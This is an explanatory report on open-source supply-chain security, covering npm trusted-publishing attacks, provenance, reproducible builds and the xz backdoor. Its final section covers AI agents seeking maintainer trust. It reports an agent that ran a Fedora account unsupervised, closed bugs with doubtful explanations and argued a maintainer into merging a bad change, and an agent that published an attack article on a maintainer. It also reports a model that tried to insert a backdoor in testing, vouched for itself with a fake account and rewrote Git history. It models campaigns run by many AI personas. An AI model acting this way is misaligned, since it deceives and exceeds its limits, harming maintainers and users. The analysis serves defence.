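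Another way to avoid attacks on a pipeline is to publish by hand, which the OpenJS Foundation recommends at least for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. An attacker then cannot use the pipeline to upload anything, but the release depends entirely on the maintainer's honesty and the security of their computer.

### A record that nobody read

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 of the company's npm packages. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an early analysis by the security firm BoostSecurity, explains why the registry accepted them.

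Red Hat's project protected its main branch, so that changes needed a reviewed pull request. This rule worked, and the attacker never got past it. Instead, the attacker created temporary branches in the same repository and put a false release workflow in each. npm's trusted publishing checked the name of the repository and the filename of the workflow, and both were right. It does not check the branch unless the maintainer sets up an extra restriction, which Red Hat apparently had not done. (BoostSecurity inferred this from the fact that the uploads succeeded.)

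The provenance records were accurate and contained good evidence of the attack. One named a branch that had existed for about a second and had a meaningless string of characters in its name. Anyone who accepted releases only from the main branch could have rejected the package automatically. BoostSecurity says the usual check only confirms that a package has provenance from the expected repository. It compares this to the browser padlock, which people took as a sign of an honest website when it meant only that the connection was encrypted.

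Checking which branch a package came from would have caught the Red Hat packages but not TanStack's, which came from the main branch. It would also have missed the attack on dforge-mcp, an npm package, on 9 September 2026. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this attack, based on findings from the security firm CloudSEK. The attacker misused the maintainer's account, which could change the main branch directly, for 105 minutes. The attacker altered three lines so that any change to the main branch would start a release, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended.

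The first malicious release was faulty and would not install. The second worked and remained the newest version for about 35 minutes. Its provenance record was valid and listed the attacker's commit. CloudSEK found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in GitHub or npm, and described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release. In this case, an alert would have given the maintainer 14 minutes' warning.

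Attackers had also published malicious packages with valid provenance in August, including in the keyv attack early that month. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications, all with valid provenance. Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm* says this malware also stole credentials and spread to every package the victim maintained.

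### When npm trusted an old address

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. npm stored the name of a maintainer's trusted repository but not the permanent number that GitHub gives every repository. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could register the old name and publish the package from there.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package, because npm tied the settings to the permanent number after the first successful release. Bloom Security still counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were not widely used. The firm tested the whole attack on its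 own packages and repositories, and the resulting release had valid provenance. Myers said nobody knows whether a real attacker used the flaw.

Bloom Security reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. The firm says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that new trusted-publishing settings would expire after 48 hours unless the project used them to publish. This limits the risk from an old name, which could previously last for years, to two days.

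### Which attackers signing stops

Signatures and provenance can stop an attack only if someone checks them. When users do check them and know which signer and repository to expect, the protection depends heavily on what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker does | Signature | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a file on a download server or in transit | Stops it | Stops it |
| Publishes an impostor package | Stops it | Stops it |
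| Uploads a package with a stolen token | Stops it if the thief has no signing key | Stops it if users insist on a record |
| Runs code inside the project's pipeline | Does not stop it if the pipeline signs releases | Does not stop it at Level 2; Level 3 closes some routes |
| Takes over a maintainer's GitHub account | Stops it only if the signing key is separate from the account | Does not stop it, though the record may contain clues |
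| Becomes a maintainer | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The evidence for the first row is mathematical, because nobody can alter a file and keep its fingerprint. For impostors, SLSA describes an attack in which someone registers a package under a name that a company uses internally, hoping that the company's computers will fetch that package instead. Level 2 provenance protects against this because the impostor cannot produce it from the company's own repository. The protection fails if the user doesn't know which repository to expect, as is common with lookalike packages, because an impostor can sign a package and give it valid provenance from their own repository.

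The 2026 attacks are indirect evidence that the protection works. None of the attackers is known to have forged a signature. They got valid ones by taking over an account or getting their code into a pipeline, which suggests that forgery was impractical. But these cases drew attention partly because their provenance was valid, so we cannot tell from them how many attackers gave up when they could not get a valid record.

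Adnan Khan, a security researcher quoted by BoostSecurity, says that trusted publishing has turned GitHub credentials into the new npm tokens. The September attack fits his description, since anyone who could change the code could also publish it. Even so, the project is better off than before. It used to have two kinds of credential worth stealing, and someone with the npm token could publish without leaving a trace in the repository. An attacker who has to go through GitHub leaves commits, branches and log entries, and may run into a rule that requires review.

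npm introduced a further obstacle in May 2026. With staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it using a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. BoostSecurity thinks that this would have stopped the Red Hat attack, and it would probably have stopped TanStack's as well, since the attacker had only the pipeline's token. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan to finish before they can approve a release. Staged publishing is optional, and BoostSecurity expects few maintainers to turn it on. It would be no obstacle to someone like Jia Tan, who would be the person approving the release.

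## Would reproducible builds have exposed the xz backdoor?

An ordinary reproducible build would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Rebuilding shows whether a finished package matches its source, and the source that Debian used already contained the malicious script. Comparing a build from the maintainer's tarball with one from the public repository, a less common check, would probably have revealed the backdoor.

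### What a second build can show

Suppose three outside groups build a library from the same source and with the same tools as a distribution. Their copies all have the same fingerprint, but the distribution's copy has a different one. Somebody has probably tampered with the distribution's build machine. To hide this, the attacker would have to tamper with the other three machines in the same way. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the SolarWinds attack as proof that the danger is real. He adds that a record of the tools used in each build helps people find packages built with a tool that later turns out to be compromised.

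The comparison works only if untampered builds of the same source are identical, and many are not at first. Some programs write the build date into their manual pages, and others produce different output when built in different time zones. Volunteers in the Reproducible Builds project find these differences and send patches to remove them.

The project tests Debian's packages in two ways. In a stress test, it builds each package twice under deliberately varied conditions. This shows whether a package can be reproduced, but the copy that users download might still differ. The newer service reproduce.debian.net therefore tries to rebuild the packages that Debian ships, using Debian's record of how it built each one. Reproducible Builds (2026) calls this distinction essential, because only the second test can reveal a compromised build system.

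Reproducible builds would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because every rebuilder would have started from Jia Tan's tarball and produced the same backdoored library as Debian.

### Building from two sources

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025), who helps develop the Linux distribution NixOS, proposed building a library from both its tarball and its repository and comparing the results. If the library builds reproducibly and the extra files in the tarball are harmless, the results should be identical, so a difference is a reason to investigate.

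Malka first tried this on a clean version of xz, and the two libraries were identical. The libraries from the backdoored version, 5.6.1, were also identical, because the attacker's script did nothing outside a Debian- or Fedora-style package build. They differed only when he added the setting that the script checked for. The library from the tarball was then 258 kilobytes instead of 210, and it contained function names that the other lacked.

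Malka concedes in a footnote that his title is "a little bit catchy", since the check would have found nothing on NixOS in 2024. That result would have been correct, because the library NixOS users received had no working backdoor. Debian's users did receive a working backdoor, so comparing Debian's package with a build from the repository should have shown a difference on the first day. The attacker could not have avoided this by making the script more selective, because the backdoor was useful only if it was in the packages Debian shipped.

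Two cases with made-up fingerprints show what the method can and cannot detect. In both, the clean library's fingerprint is 27fa and the backdoored library's is 9c41. In the first case, the malicious script is only in the tarball, as it was in the real attack. In the second, the attacker has also committed it to the repository.

| Build | Script only in the tarball | Script also in the repository |
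|---|---|---|
| Debian's package, built from the tarball | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| Independent rebuild from the same tarball | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| Build from the repository | 27fa | 9c41 |

The first two rows agree in both cases, so an ordinary rebuild always passes. The third row differs only when the script is missing from the repository. If the script is in the repository too, all three builds agree because they all come from the same malicious source. For the same reason, comparing builds would not have exposed the keyv attack.

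### Why NixOS used the tarball

NixOS packagers usually prefer the archive that GitHub generates from the repository, so Malka was surprised to find that NixOS had distributed the malicious version of xz. This happened because of the order in which NixOS builds its software. It starts with a small set of ready-made programs and uses them to build its basic tools in stages, so that users have to trust as few outside programs as possible.

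Some of those tools, including a collection of basic commands called coreutils, come as source archives compressed with xz, so NixOS has to build xz early. Building it from the repository requires Autoconf, which generates build scripts, but NixOS cannot build Autoconf until it has xz. The maintainer's tarball avoids this circular dependency because it already includes the generated scripts.

Malka suggests building xz a second time from the repository, once Autoconf is available, and holding back the release if the two libraries differ. To see whether this would be practical for other basic packages too, he checked 17 versions of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023. xz was reproducible in all of them. Twelve contained one or two basic packages that were not, but these were consistently the same ones, such as the GCC compiler until 2021, so NixOS could leave them out and check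 the rest.

Comparing the files in the tarball with those in the repository, a seemingly simpler check that someone proposed for NixOS, would flag many legitimate differences. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards such differences as a useful feature, because a maintainer can include generated files that save users from needing extra tools. In xz 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025, a single generated script, `configure`, adds 26,434 lines that are not in the repository. The attacker had added only about 30 lines to a much smaller script. An alert for every such difference would soon lose its value, whereas comparing the finished libraries ignores any extra file that has no effect on them.

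### What a careful packager could have noticed

In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen (2025) examined whether a person could have found those lines. He audited Debian's xz package by checking its signatures, comparing its tarballs with one another and with the repository, and reading the commits between versions. He concluded that the backdoor was not "detectable with reasonable effort", even for a diligent packager who followed Debian's best practices.

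Jia Tan had added the test files with little explanation, but Kekäläinen says such sloppy commits are very common. Reading the build script would hardly have helped either, since even legitimate scripts of this type are full of commands that run other commands.

Kekäläinen found one small clue in the altered script, which was labelled version 30, while genuine copies in other packages were at 3 or 5. An expert in these tools might have noticed, but he thinks routinely comparing every such file with its namesakes elsewhere would take an insane amount of work. He already knew where the backdoor was, and hindsight usually makes clues look more obvious than they were, so his negative answer is fairly convincing. However, it applies to people reading files, and Malka's comparison does not require anyone to understand the script.

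Kekäläinen also found that Debian makes auditing harder than it needs to be. Only 93% of its source packages have a history on Debian's code server, and important ones such as coreutils and Bash do not. He knew of no system that checked whether the source in Debian came from the original project, and he had seen packagers make tarballs by hand because it was easier than fixing their settings. He would like Debian's developers to agree on a common workflow so that unusual steps stand out.

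Debian has since filled part of this gap. In March 2026 Lucas Nussbaum announced Debaudit, which, according to Reproducible Builds, checks that a Debian source package faithfully represents either the original project's release or the repository where Debian keeps its packaging work. This would catch a packager who had altered a tarball, but it would probably have passed xz, because Debian's copy was identical to the tarball Jia Tan had published.

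### Tarballs that anyone can regenerate

Maintainers could also publish instructions for creating the tarball itself, so that anyone can produce an identical file from the repository. PostgreSQL, the database that Freund works on, does this. Users keep the convenience of generated files without having to trust whoever made them. The weakness, as Malka points out, is that each project has to adopt the practice separately.

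Josefsson's *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* describes an automated system that regenerates releases from their repositories. He started with five projects whose releases he had prepared himself, with reproducibility in mind. By the time of his post *Debian Taco*, the system was regenerating the tarballs of seven projects every week. Regular checks matter because build tools change, and a tarball that anyone can regenerate today may be impossible to regenerate in ten years.

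Josefsson also tried to reproduce the xz 5.8.1 tarball and gave up. It contained files from an unusual version of a build tool, which he traced to the Arch Linux distribution. He set up a copy of Arch Linux, but it had a newer version of a second tool than the one apparently used for the release. Anyone trying to reproduce version 5.6.0 would probably have had similar trouble, and could have mistaken the attacker's script for another difference caused by tool versions.

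Before comparing a release with its repository, an auditor also has to know which commit the release came from. The usual method, relying on version labels, failed for 15% of 2,984 popular Python packages in research summarised in the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds. Auditors would have had to check more than 10.3 million possible commits for those packages. The researchers' tool, VCAligner, matches file contents instead and reduced that number to under 65,000. It also separates files found only in the release from those whose contents have changed, which gives an auditor a better starting point.

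### Was the repository a riskier place to hide?

Regenerating tarballs and comparing builds both push attackers to put all their malicious code in the repository. On the day of Freund's disclosure, Russo (2024) argued in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* that this would make discovery more likely. He reasoned that good commits are small and come with an explanation, and that developers are comfortable challenging a suspicious one even if the project's main developer wrote it. He wanted Debian to prefer source taken directly from repositories and to delete generated files before building.

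Guillem Jover, who works on Debian's packaging software, doubted that it would help much. He replied to Russo that the attacker had already put most of the backdoor in the repository, inside the test files. Deleting and regenerating the build scripts would not have removed the altered script, because xz's own build tools had no record of it. A patient maintainer can also hide harmful code in ordinary commits. Jover gave the example of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write malicious code that looks innocent.

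Events in the xz repository mostly support Jover's view. Nobody objected to the test files or noticed the stray full stop that disabled Landlock, although it was visible in plain text for about a month.

However, the attacker deliberately kept the script out of the repository, which suggests they thought it would be riskier there. A script that searches the test folder and runs what it finds would look more suspicious than an unreadable test file. Committing it would also have left it in the project's history under Jia Tan's name, where tools and later readers could find it.

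Russo is probably right that moving the script into the repository would have made the attack harder, but how much harder depends on how many people read the commits. If each reader has a 5% chance of recognising the script as malicious, ten independent readers have only a 40% chance that at least one of them will catch it. XZ Utils had two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker. In a project that small, the attack would still have been quite likely to succeed. Jover accepted that Russo's plan would make an attack "a bit harder".

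Jover noted that the plan might also leave Debian unable to check the signatures that projects usually put on their tarballs. Packagers could not rely on comparing fingerprints, either. Adrian Bunk, another Debian contributor, explained in *New supply-chain security tool* (2024) that archives generated from the same commit can have different fingerprints, and that a reliable tool would have to compare their contents.

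### How much software can people reproduce?

Linux distributions have made much more progress than the Python registry.

| Software | Share of rebuilds that were identical |
|---|---|
| Debian 14, packages as shipped | Over 98% (May 2026) |
| Debian 14, stress test on ordinary PC processors | 95.4% |
| Nix, the package collection behind NixOS | Up to 93% (2024) |
| PyPI releases, rebuilt with Google's OSS Rebuild | 19.1% |

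The first figure comes from Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, which reports 23,728 successfully rebuilt packages. Linuxiac says this figure covers all architectures (types of processor), but it seems to include only the packages that Debian labels "all", which are the same for every processor. These are often easier to reproduce because many contain no machine instructions. The Reproducible Builds stress test, which covers more packages and is harder to pass, found 1,256 packages (3.3%) that built but gave differing results. The Nix figure comes from a study of ten years of packages, summarised in the June report from Reproducible Builds.

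OSS Rebuild automatically rebuilds packages from public registries. In *No Snake Oil*, a paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases and found that only 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's rebuilds were exact copies. Many of the differences in the rest were harmless, and a program they wrote to discount such differences could show that 78.9% of the OSS Rebuild packages with matching source were equivalent to the originals. This makes rebuilding far more useful for Python, but users have to trust the program's rules about which differences are harmless. Cannon points out that PyPI still has no defined way to do reproducible builds, and thinks it could introduce one without creating work for package publishers.

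Builds that were once reproducible can also stop being so. The July report describes a test of 18,904 versions of Android apps from F-Droid, an open-source app store that had already confirmed each of them as reproducible. Researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical, which comes to 78% of the total. Most failures occurred because something the app needed was no longer available. An investigator may therefore be unable to check an old release after an attack.

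### Debian makes it a rule

On 9 May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages from "testing", the collection from which it makes its next stable version, if reproduce.debian.net could not reproduce them (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages already in testing that had never been reproducible can apparently stay, and Gevers said in a follow-up message that maintainers could request exceptions.

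An attacker who takes over one of Debian's build machines will now find it much harder to get an altered package into the testing distribution, because the package should fail the reproducibility check first. But the check offers little protection against a malicious maintainer, and the backdoored version 5.6.1 of xz would presumably have passed it.

Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, a program that lets users choose how many rebuilders must confirm a package before their Debian computer installs it. The demonstration requires two. Users then don't have to rely on Debian's build machines alone, provided the rebuilders are independent of Debian and each other. But a single unreproducible dependency stops the whole installation, which would be frustrating on a computer with a lot of unusual software.

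### What if the compiler is malicious?

All these comparisons assume that nobody has tampered with the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture how someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a backdoor to the programs it builds and the same alteration to every new version of itself. The source code of both the programs and the compiler would look clean. Rebuilders using that compiler would all get the same backdoored package, with matching fingerprints.

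Attacks through compilers are rare, but they have happened. LWN cites XcodeGhost, which in 2015 used a compiler backdoor to add malicious code to about 4,000 apps in Apple's App Store.

Debian's rebuilders use older compiled packages to build newer ones, so they do not solve this problem. Josefsson's *On Binary Distribution Rebuilds* argues that checking those older packages would require still older ones, going back more than 20 years. Some of them no longer build, and Debian could not legally distribute others.

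Another approach is to start from a program so small that an expert can check every byte. Developers of Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, have one of 357 bytes. It can build only a very simple tool for writing machine instructions. That tool builds a slightly better one, and many such steps produce a modern compiler. Everything after the first program is built from source code that people can read, so malicious code can't hide in an earlier compiled version of the compiler.

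People can also check a compiler for tampering by starting from two unrelated compilers and comparing the results, a technique called diverse double-compiling. A developer builds the compiler's source with each of the two, then uses each resulting compiler to build the same source again. The first two results may differ, but both should behave as the source says, so the second two should be identical. To escape notice, an attacker would have to compromise both starting compilers in a compatible way. In February 2026 Reproducible Builds reported on pnut, Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler, which can build itself using any standard command shell (the program that runs typed commands). Huberdeau proposes using pnut for diverse double-compiling.

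A trusted seed would not have stopped the xz attacker, whose malicious code was in the source. The staged build even helped the attacker on NixOS, because it was the reason NixOS needed a ready-made tarball. It also creates a weak point in Malka's method. The suspect copy of xz unpacks the source code of tools that NixOS uses for the second build, so in theory it could tamper with that build and make the two libraries match. Malka thinks this would be extremely difficult and accepts the risk.

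## Can an AI agent earn or borrow a maintainer's trust?

Signatures, provenance and rebuilding can show that a release matches what a project's maintainers put into it. But people still have to choose the maintainers, and they mostly choose contributors with a record of useful work. AI agents can now do such work, so somebody could use an agent to build a record as Jia Tan did, or could take over an account that already has a record.

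### 103 pull requests in two weeks

In February 2026 the security company Socket described an AI agent using GitHub under the name Kai Gritun. In about two weeks the agent opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, and maintainers merged some of them into well-known projects. It then emailed maintainers, offering to contribute to their projects and citing the merged work.

CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes an email sent to Nolan Lawson, who works for Socket and maintains PouchDB, a JavaScript database. The sender claimed to be "an autonomous AI agent" with at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents.

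Socket found no malicious code in the contributions, but it argued that agents able to send so many pull requests could help set up later supply-chain attacks. Socket sells tools that block malicious packages, so it benefits when companies worry about this. Anyone could check its figures against GitHub's public records, but the link to future attacks is Socket's interpretation, and somebody who only wanted to show off an agent might have done the same.

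People were padding their records before AI agents could do it for them. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes users who made their profiles look more impressive by interacting with closed discussions and pull requests. A maintainer who looked closely would have seen that this activity was worthless. Kai Gritun's merged patches were harder to dismiss because other maintainers had read them and found them useful.

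However, Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests were spread across 95 repositories, barely more than one each. Jia Tan concentrated on a few projects, above all XZ Utils, until its maintainer, Lasse Collin, came to rely on the help. A maintainer has little reason to give commit rights to someone who fixed one small thing and moved on. Kai Gritun's record is therefore good evidence that an agent can get code into respected projects, but not that it can become a maintainer of one.

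### An old account and a bad fix

The next case, at Fedora in May 2026, involved a volunteer's account. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces the account's activity in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, back to at least 2016. The volunteer had never been especially active, but the record was genuine and much older than today's AI agents.

On 27 May Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, wrote to the project's mailing lists that an AI agent seemed to be running the account without supervision. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs that it had no authority to fix in Fedora, and had closed others with comments that repeated the original report or gave plausible but doubtful explanations. Williamson later traced the behaviour back to 7 April, seven weeks before he noticed it.

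The agent had also sent changes to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. It described one as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the change preserved an option for the kernel (the core of the operating system) that seemed unrelated to the failure. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with new justifications, which in Williamson's words "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

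Two of the agent's changes were released in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May, the day before Williamson's message. By 28 May the developers had reversed both in the project's code. Fedora also removed the account's privileges. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious.

Someone identifying himself as the account's owner wrote in emails that his credentials had been stolen. Williamson noticed that the emails did not read like the owner's earlier messages, and that the GitHub account identified in them as genuine was only an hour old, so it is uncertain who wrote them. Nobody has established who ran the agent or what it was for.

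Martin Kolman, one of Anaconda's developers, said the team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from "what initially looked like a new eager contributor". The replies were a bit weird but still plausible. He said the preparation for an attack could look very similar, as it had with xz, but he did not claim that this was an attack.

Kolman's description also suggests that the maintainer seems to have given in to persistence rather than to the reputation of an account with a long history. That account had permission to reassign and close bugs in Fedora, but the changes to Anaconda came from a separate GitHub account, and the developers took its user for a newcomer.

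In a commentary on the case, The Context (2026) argues that code review depends on contributors who fear rejection and damage to their reputation, whereas an agent can produce rebuttals without limit. The problem is only partly new, since the people who pressed Collin to share control of XZ Utils also used disposable names. But unlike them, an agent doesn't get tired of arguing. A maintainer can always close a pull request without answering every point, though that takes some firmness when the sender might be a sincere volunteer.

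Old accounts are still worth stealing because an AI agent can write a hundred patches in a fortnight but can't backdate ten years of entries in somebody else's bug tracker. Attackers can steal or buy an account with such a record, or open accounts now and have agents do small, harmless jobs with them until the accounts are needed. Maintainers who look up a contributor may take an account from 2016 as proof that they are dealing with a person, when it proves only that a person once used the account.

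### Would two-factor login have helped?

Fedora's developers had argued since the xz attack about two-factor login, which prevents someone from getting into an account with only a stolen password. In June 2024, Zbyszek (2024) told Fedora's "provenpackagers", who can change most of the distribution's packages, that they "SHOULD" turn it on, but that nobody would check. One of them replied that he was considering giving up the role if two-factor login became a condition.

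The agent revived the argument over two-factor authentication. In *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, gotmax23 proposed making it compulsory for the group, and an administrator found that 59 of the 114 members had not set it up. Fedora's engineering committee approved the rule by seven votes to none on 23 June 2026. *Two-factor authentication required for provenpackager members* (Maxwell, 2026) announced the rule and gave existing members until 24 September to comply. Those who missed the deadline would lose their extra rights until they complied.

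The committee has not decided what to do about the 1,376 ordinary packagers. Fedora Project Wiki's *Two-Factor Authentication Requirement for Packagers* (2026), a rule drafted in April before anyone had noticed the agent, was still awaiting approval in August. Some of the obstacles are technical. Contributors to a discussion that decathorpe (2026) opened, *Upcoming Change Proposal for making 2FA mandatory for all packagers*, wanted better support for hardware keys and an easier way to recover a locked account. One committee member had reluctantly voted for the smaller rule, hoping it would finally get these problems fixed, but would vote against extending the current system to everyone.

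Supporters of a wider rule say that nobody will prioritise the improvements until the second factor is compulsory. Fedora's experience supports their view, since about half of its most powerful packagers still relied on a password alone after two years of a rule that nobody enforced.

It is unclear whether either rule would have stopped the agent. It worked through Bugzilla and GitHub, which have their own logins, and GitHub has required two-factor login from contributors since 2023. Two-factor login makes a trusted account harder to steal, but as opponents pointed out after the xz attack, it does nothing against a maintainer who is the attacker.

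### What a patient attack costs

An attacker who wants to repeat the xz operation needs skill, labour and calendar time, and must accept some risk of exposure. AI lowers some of these barriers far more than others.

Gaining a maintainer's trust mostly takes the ability to write patches that the maintainer will accept, which agents now have. Building the backdoor is harder. Even the xz attacker's code was slow and caused memory errors, though an AI model that tested it on several systems beforehand might have caught both faults. Neither Kai Gritun nor the Fedora agent tried to build a backdoor, so their cases don't show how well an agent would do it.

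The saving in labour is easier to estimate. More than 500 patches carry Jia Tan's name. If each took two hours, including correspondence, 500 would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. An agent would do the same work for $2,500 at an assumed $5 a patch. These prices are only illustrative, but even at ten times the price, the agent would cost a quarter as much. An agent working at Kai Gritun's rate of about seven pull requests a day would submit 500 in about ten weeks.

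Calendar time is much harder to reduce. Jia Tan took 14 months to get commit rights, much of it spent waiting for Collin to read patches, answer emails and get used to having help. Sending him seven patches a day would have overwhelmed him and probably made him suspicious.

But waiting is cheaper with an agent. A team that spends 28 months on an operation needs salaries and could be doing other work, while an agent that sends two patches a month and is otherwise idle costs almost nothing. The target may still change in the meantime, as systemd did during the xz operation, but an attacker who lost one project that way would still have agents in others.

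A false identity may be more likely to be exposed if an AI agent runs it, because agents behave oddly in ways that people notice. But the attacker loses less when that happens. The xz attacker lost more than two years of skilled work, while someone running an agent might lose a few thousand dollars and start again under another name. An attacker who rents a commercial AI model also leaves a record of the campaign with the company that runs it, which might notice and close the account. The attacker could avoid this by running a downloadable model on private computers.

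With cheap labour and a long wait, the obvious strategy is to run many slow campaigns at once.

### A hundred false contributors

Suppose an attacker creates 100 personas (false identities), each helping a different project, and each has a 3% chance of gaining commit rights within two years. The 3% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. A single persona would almost certainly fail, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, three would succeed.

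A human team would struggle to do this. On the figures above, the labour for 100 personas would cost $10 million with people and $250,000 with agents. The xz attacker seems to have used several names too, but all on the same target.

The outcomes would not really be independent, because personas run by one AI model from similar instructions would share habits of writing and programming. *The Web of Slop* gives a small example from MCP Gateway, a project for managing connections between AI systems and other software. Two accounts with no history there commented on the same issue within a few days, and a maintainer noticed that the comments had the same structure. This is one person's impression, but it shows that someone may need very little material to connect two accounts.

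Shared habits also mean that the personas would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model is convincing enough to fool maintainers at all, and that each persona then has a 10% chance of success. Each persona's overall chance is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 30%, rather than the 95% it would be if their outcomes were independent. Adding more personas would hardly raise that 30%.

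Exposing one account can also lead to others. Within three hours of his first message about the Fedora account, Williamson had linked it to two GitHub accounts and one on the server of KDE, a desktop project. He then warned maintainers who had received related changes. One of those changes was to a component of the LXQt desktop that gives administration tools extra privileges, so compromising it would be useful to an attacker.

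Warnings can spread much further than that. Fortune (2024) reported that the alert that followed the OpenJS emails in 2024 was addressed to all open-source maintainers. In April 2026, Robinson (2026) sent an alert, *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack*, about people using Slack to deceive developers, and it soon reached a second security mailing list.

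Suppose each persona has a 3% chance of succeeding, as before, and a 1% chance of being caught in a way that unmasks all the others in time to stop them. The attacker then needs at least one persona to succeed and none to be caught in this way. With *n* personas, the probability of that is 0.99ⁿ − 0.96ⁿ.

| Number of personas | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success if one exposure stops them all |
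|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 24% |
| 50 | 78% | 48% |
| 100 | 95% | 35% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 13% |

On these assumptions, the attacker does best with about 46 personas, and each one beyond that does more harm than good. A careful attacker would try to get back to the middle column by using different models, writing styles and working hours, and by never letting two personas meet. That takes planning, but much less labour than writing the patches would once have taken. A warning also does not always unmask anyone. The xz discovery, for example, made maintainers everywhere more alert, but as far as anyone knows it did not expose another operation by the same people.

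The number of good targets may be the tighter limit. If Freund is right that only about ten projects offered the kind of access that xz did, a hundred personas would have to share them, and several newcomers in the same small project would attract attention. Most would end up in other projects, where commit rights might be easier to get but less useful. Gaining commit rights is also only the first stage of an attack.

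### How strong are the reasons for doubt?

Trust still takes months to earn, however fast an agent writes, which is a good reason not to expect a sudden wave of AI maintainers. The delay is less of an obstacle to an attacker who is willing to wait, because agents reduce the effort of waiting, and it doesn't stop one who steals an established account. Some projects, such as event-stream, have also given newcomers control after less work than XZ Utils required.

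Time gives maintainers more chances to get to know a contributor. The Context quotes a maintainer who bans AI contributions and says the ban works while contributions "stay at a level where I have time to talk at length". A capable agent can also keep up a long written conversation, so this may not remain a reliable test. Meeting in person, as Debian's packagers do, would be a more useful one. An attacker could hire someone to turn up as one persona, but hiring people for 100 personas would bring back much of the labour cost that AI had removed. But requiring meetings would also exclude honest volunteers who can't travel or prefer to stay anonymous.

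Maintainers have also become warier, and some projects now have rules on AI contributions. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, requires a person who can show that they understand the change. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, hid an instruction telling agents to include the rare word "biblioklept" in anything they write to the project. An automatic check for the word should catch people who send an agent's work without reading it, but an attacker who reads the instructions can delete the word.

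Some maintainers are also warier than others. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that poor AI submissions were mostly going to the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with them. Maintainers of smaller projects were worried. "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this," said James Ranson, who maintains Trickster. A patient attacker is more likely to look for a widely used project with one tired maintainer, as happened with XZ Utils. If that maintainer is also sorting through bad AI patches, they may especially welcome a polite contributor whose patches always work.

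So far, agents' mistakes have probably protected projects more than the rules have. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded by publishing an angry article about his character, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An agent trying to win a maintainer's confidence would not do that. The Fedora agent was noticed because it closed and reassigned so many bugs that someone eventually looked at them together.

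Models have since improved greatly, and a later case was more serious. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's model had spent 34 hours trying to insert the backdoor. When challenged, it used a second false account to vouch for itself and rewrote the Git history. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, attributes the description of the incident to Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model told a real maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

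This partly supports the sceptics, because the maintainer had evidently noticed something wrong, and 34 hours is far less time than the xz attacker was willing to spend. But the model used a false supporter, as the xz attacker seems to have done, without a team of people to play the parts. Its impatience may also be easier to correct than a lack of skill, because somebody running an agent can tell it to send one patch a fortnight and never argue.

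As agents get better at programming, maintainers also lose some of the evidence they have relied on. The Anaconda change drew objections because it did not fix the bug. A more capable agent would be more likely to send a correct fix, which the maintainer would have good reason to merge. A patient attacker needs only correct fixes to build trust for the first year or two.

The known agents were also unusually easy to find. Kai Gritun said in emails that an AI had written them, and the Fedora agent left dozens of wrong entries in a public bug tracker. An agent that occasionally sent good patches under an ordinary name would look like any other helpful newcomer, and nobody knows how many such agents there are.

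## Can reviewers keep up with AI-written code, and can AI reviewers help?

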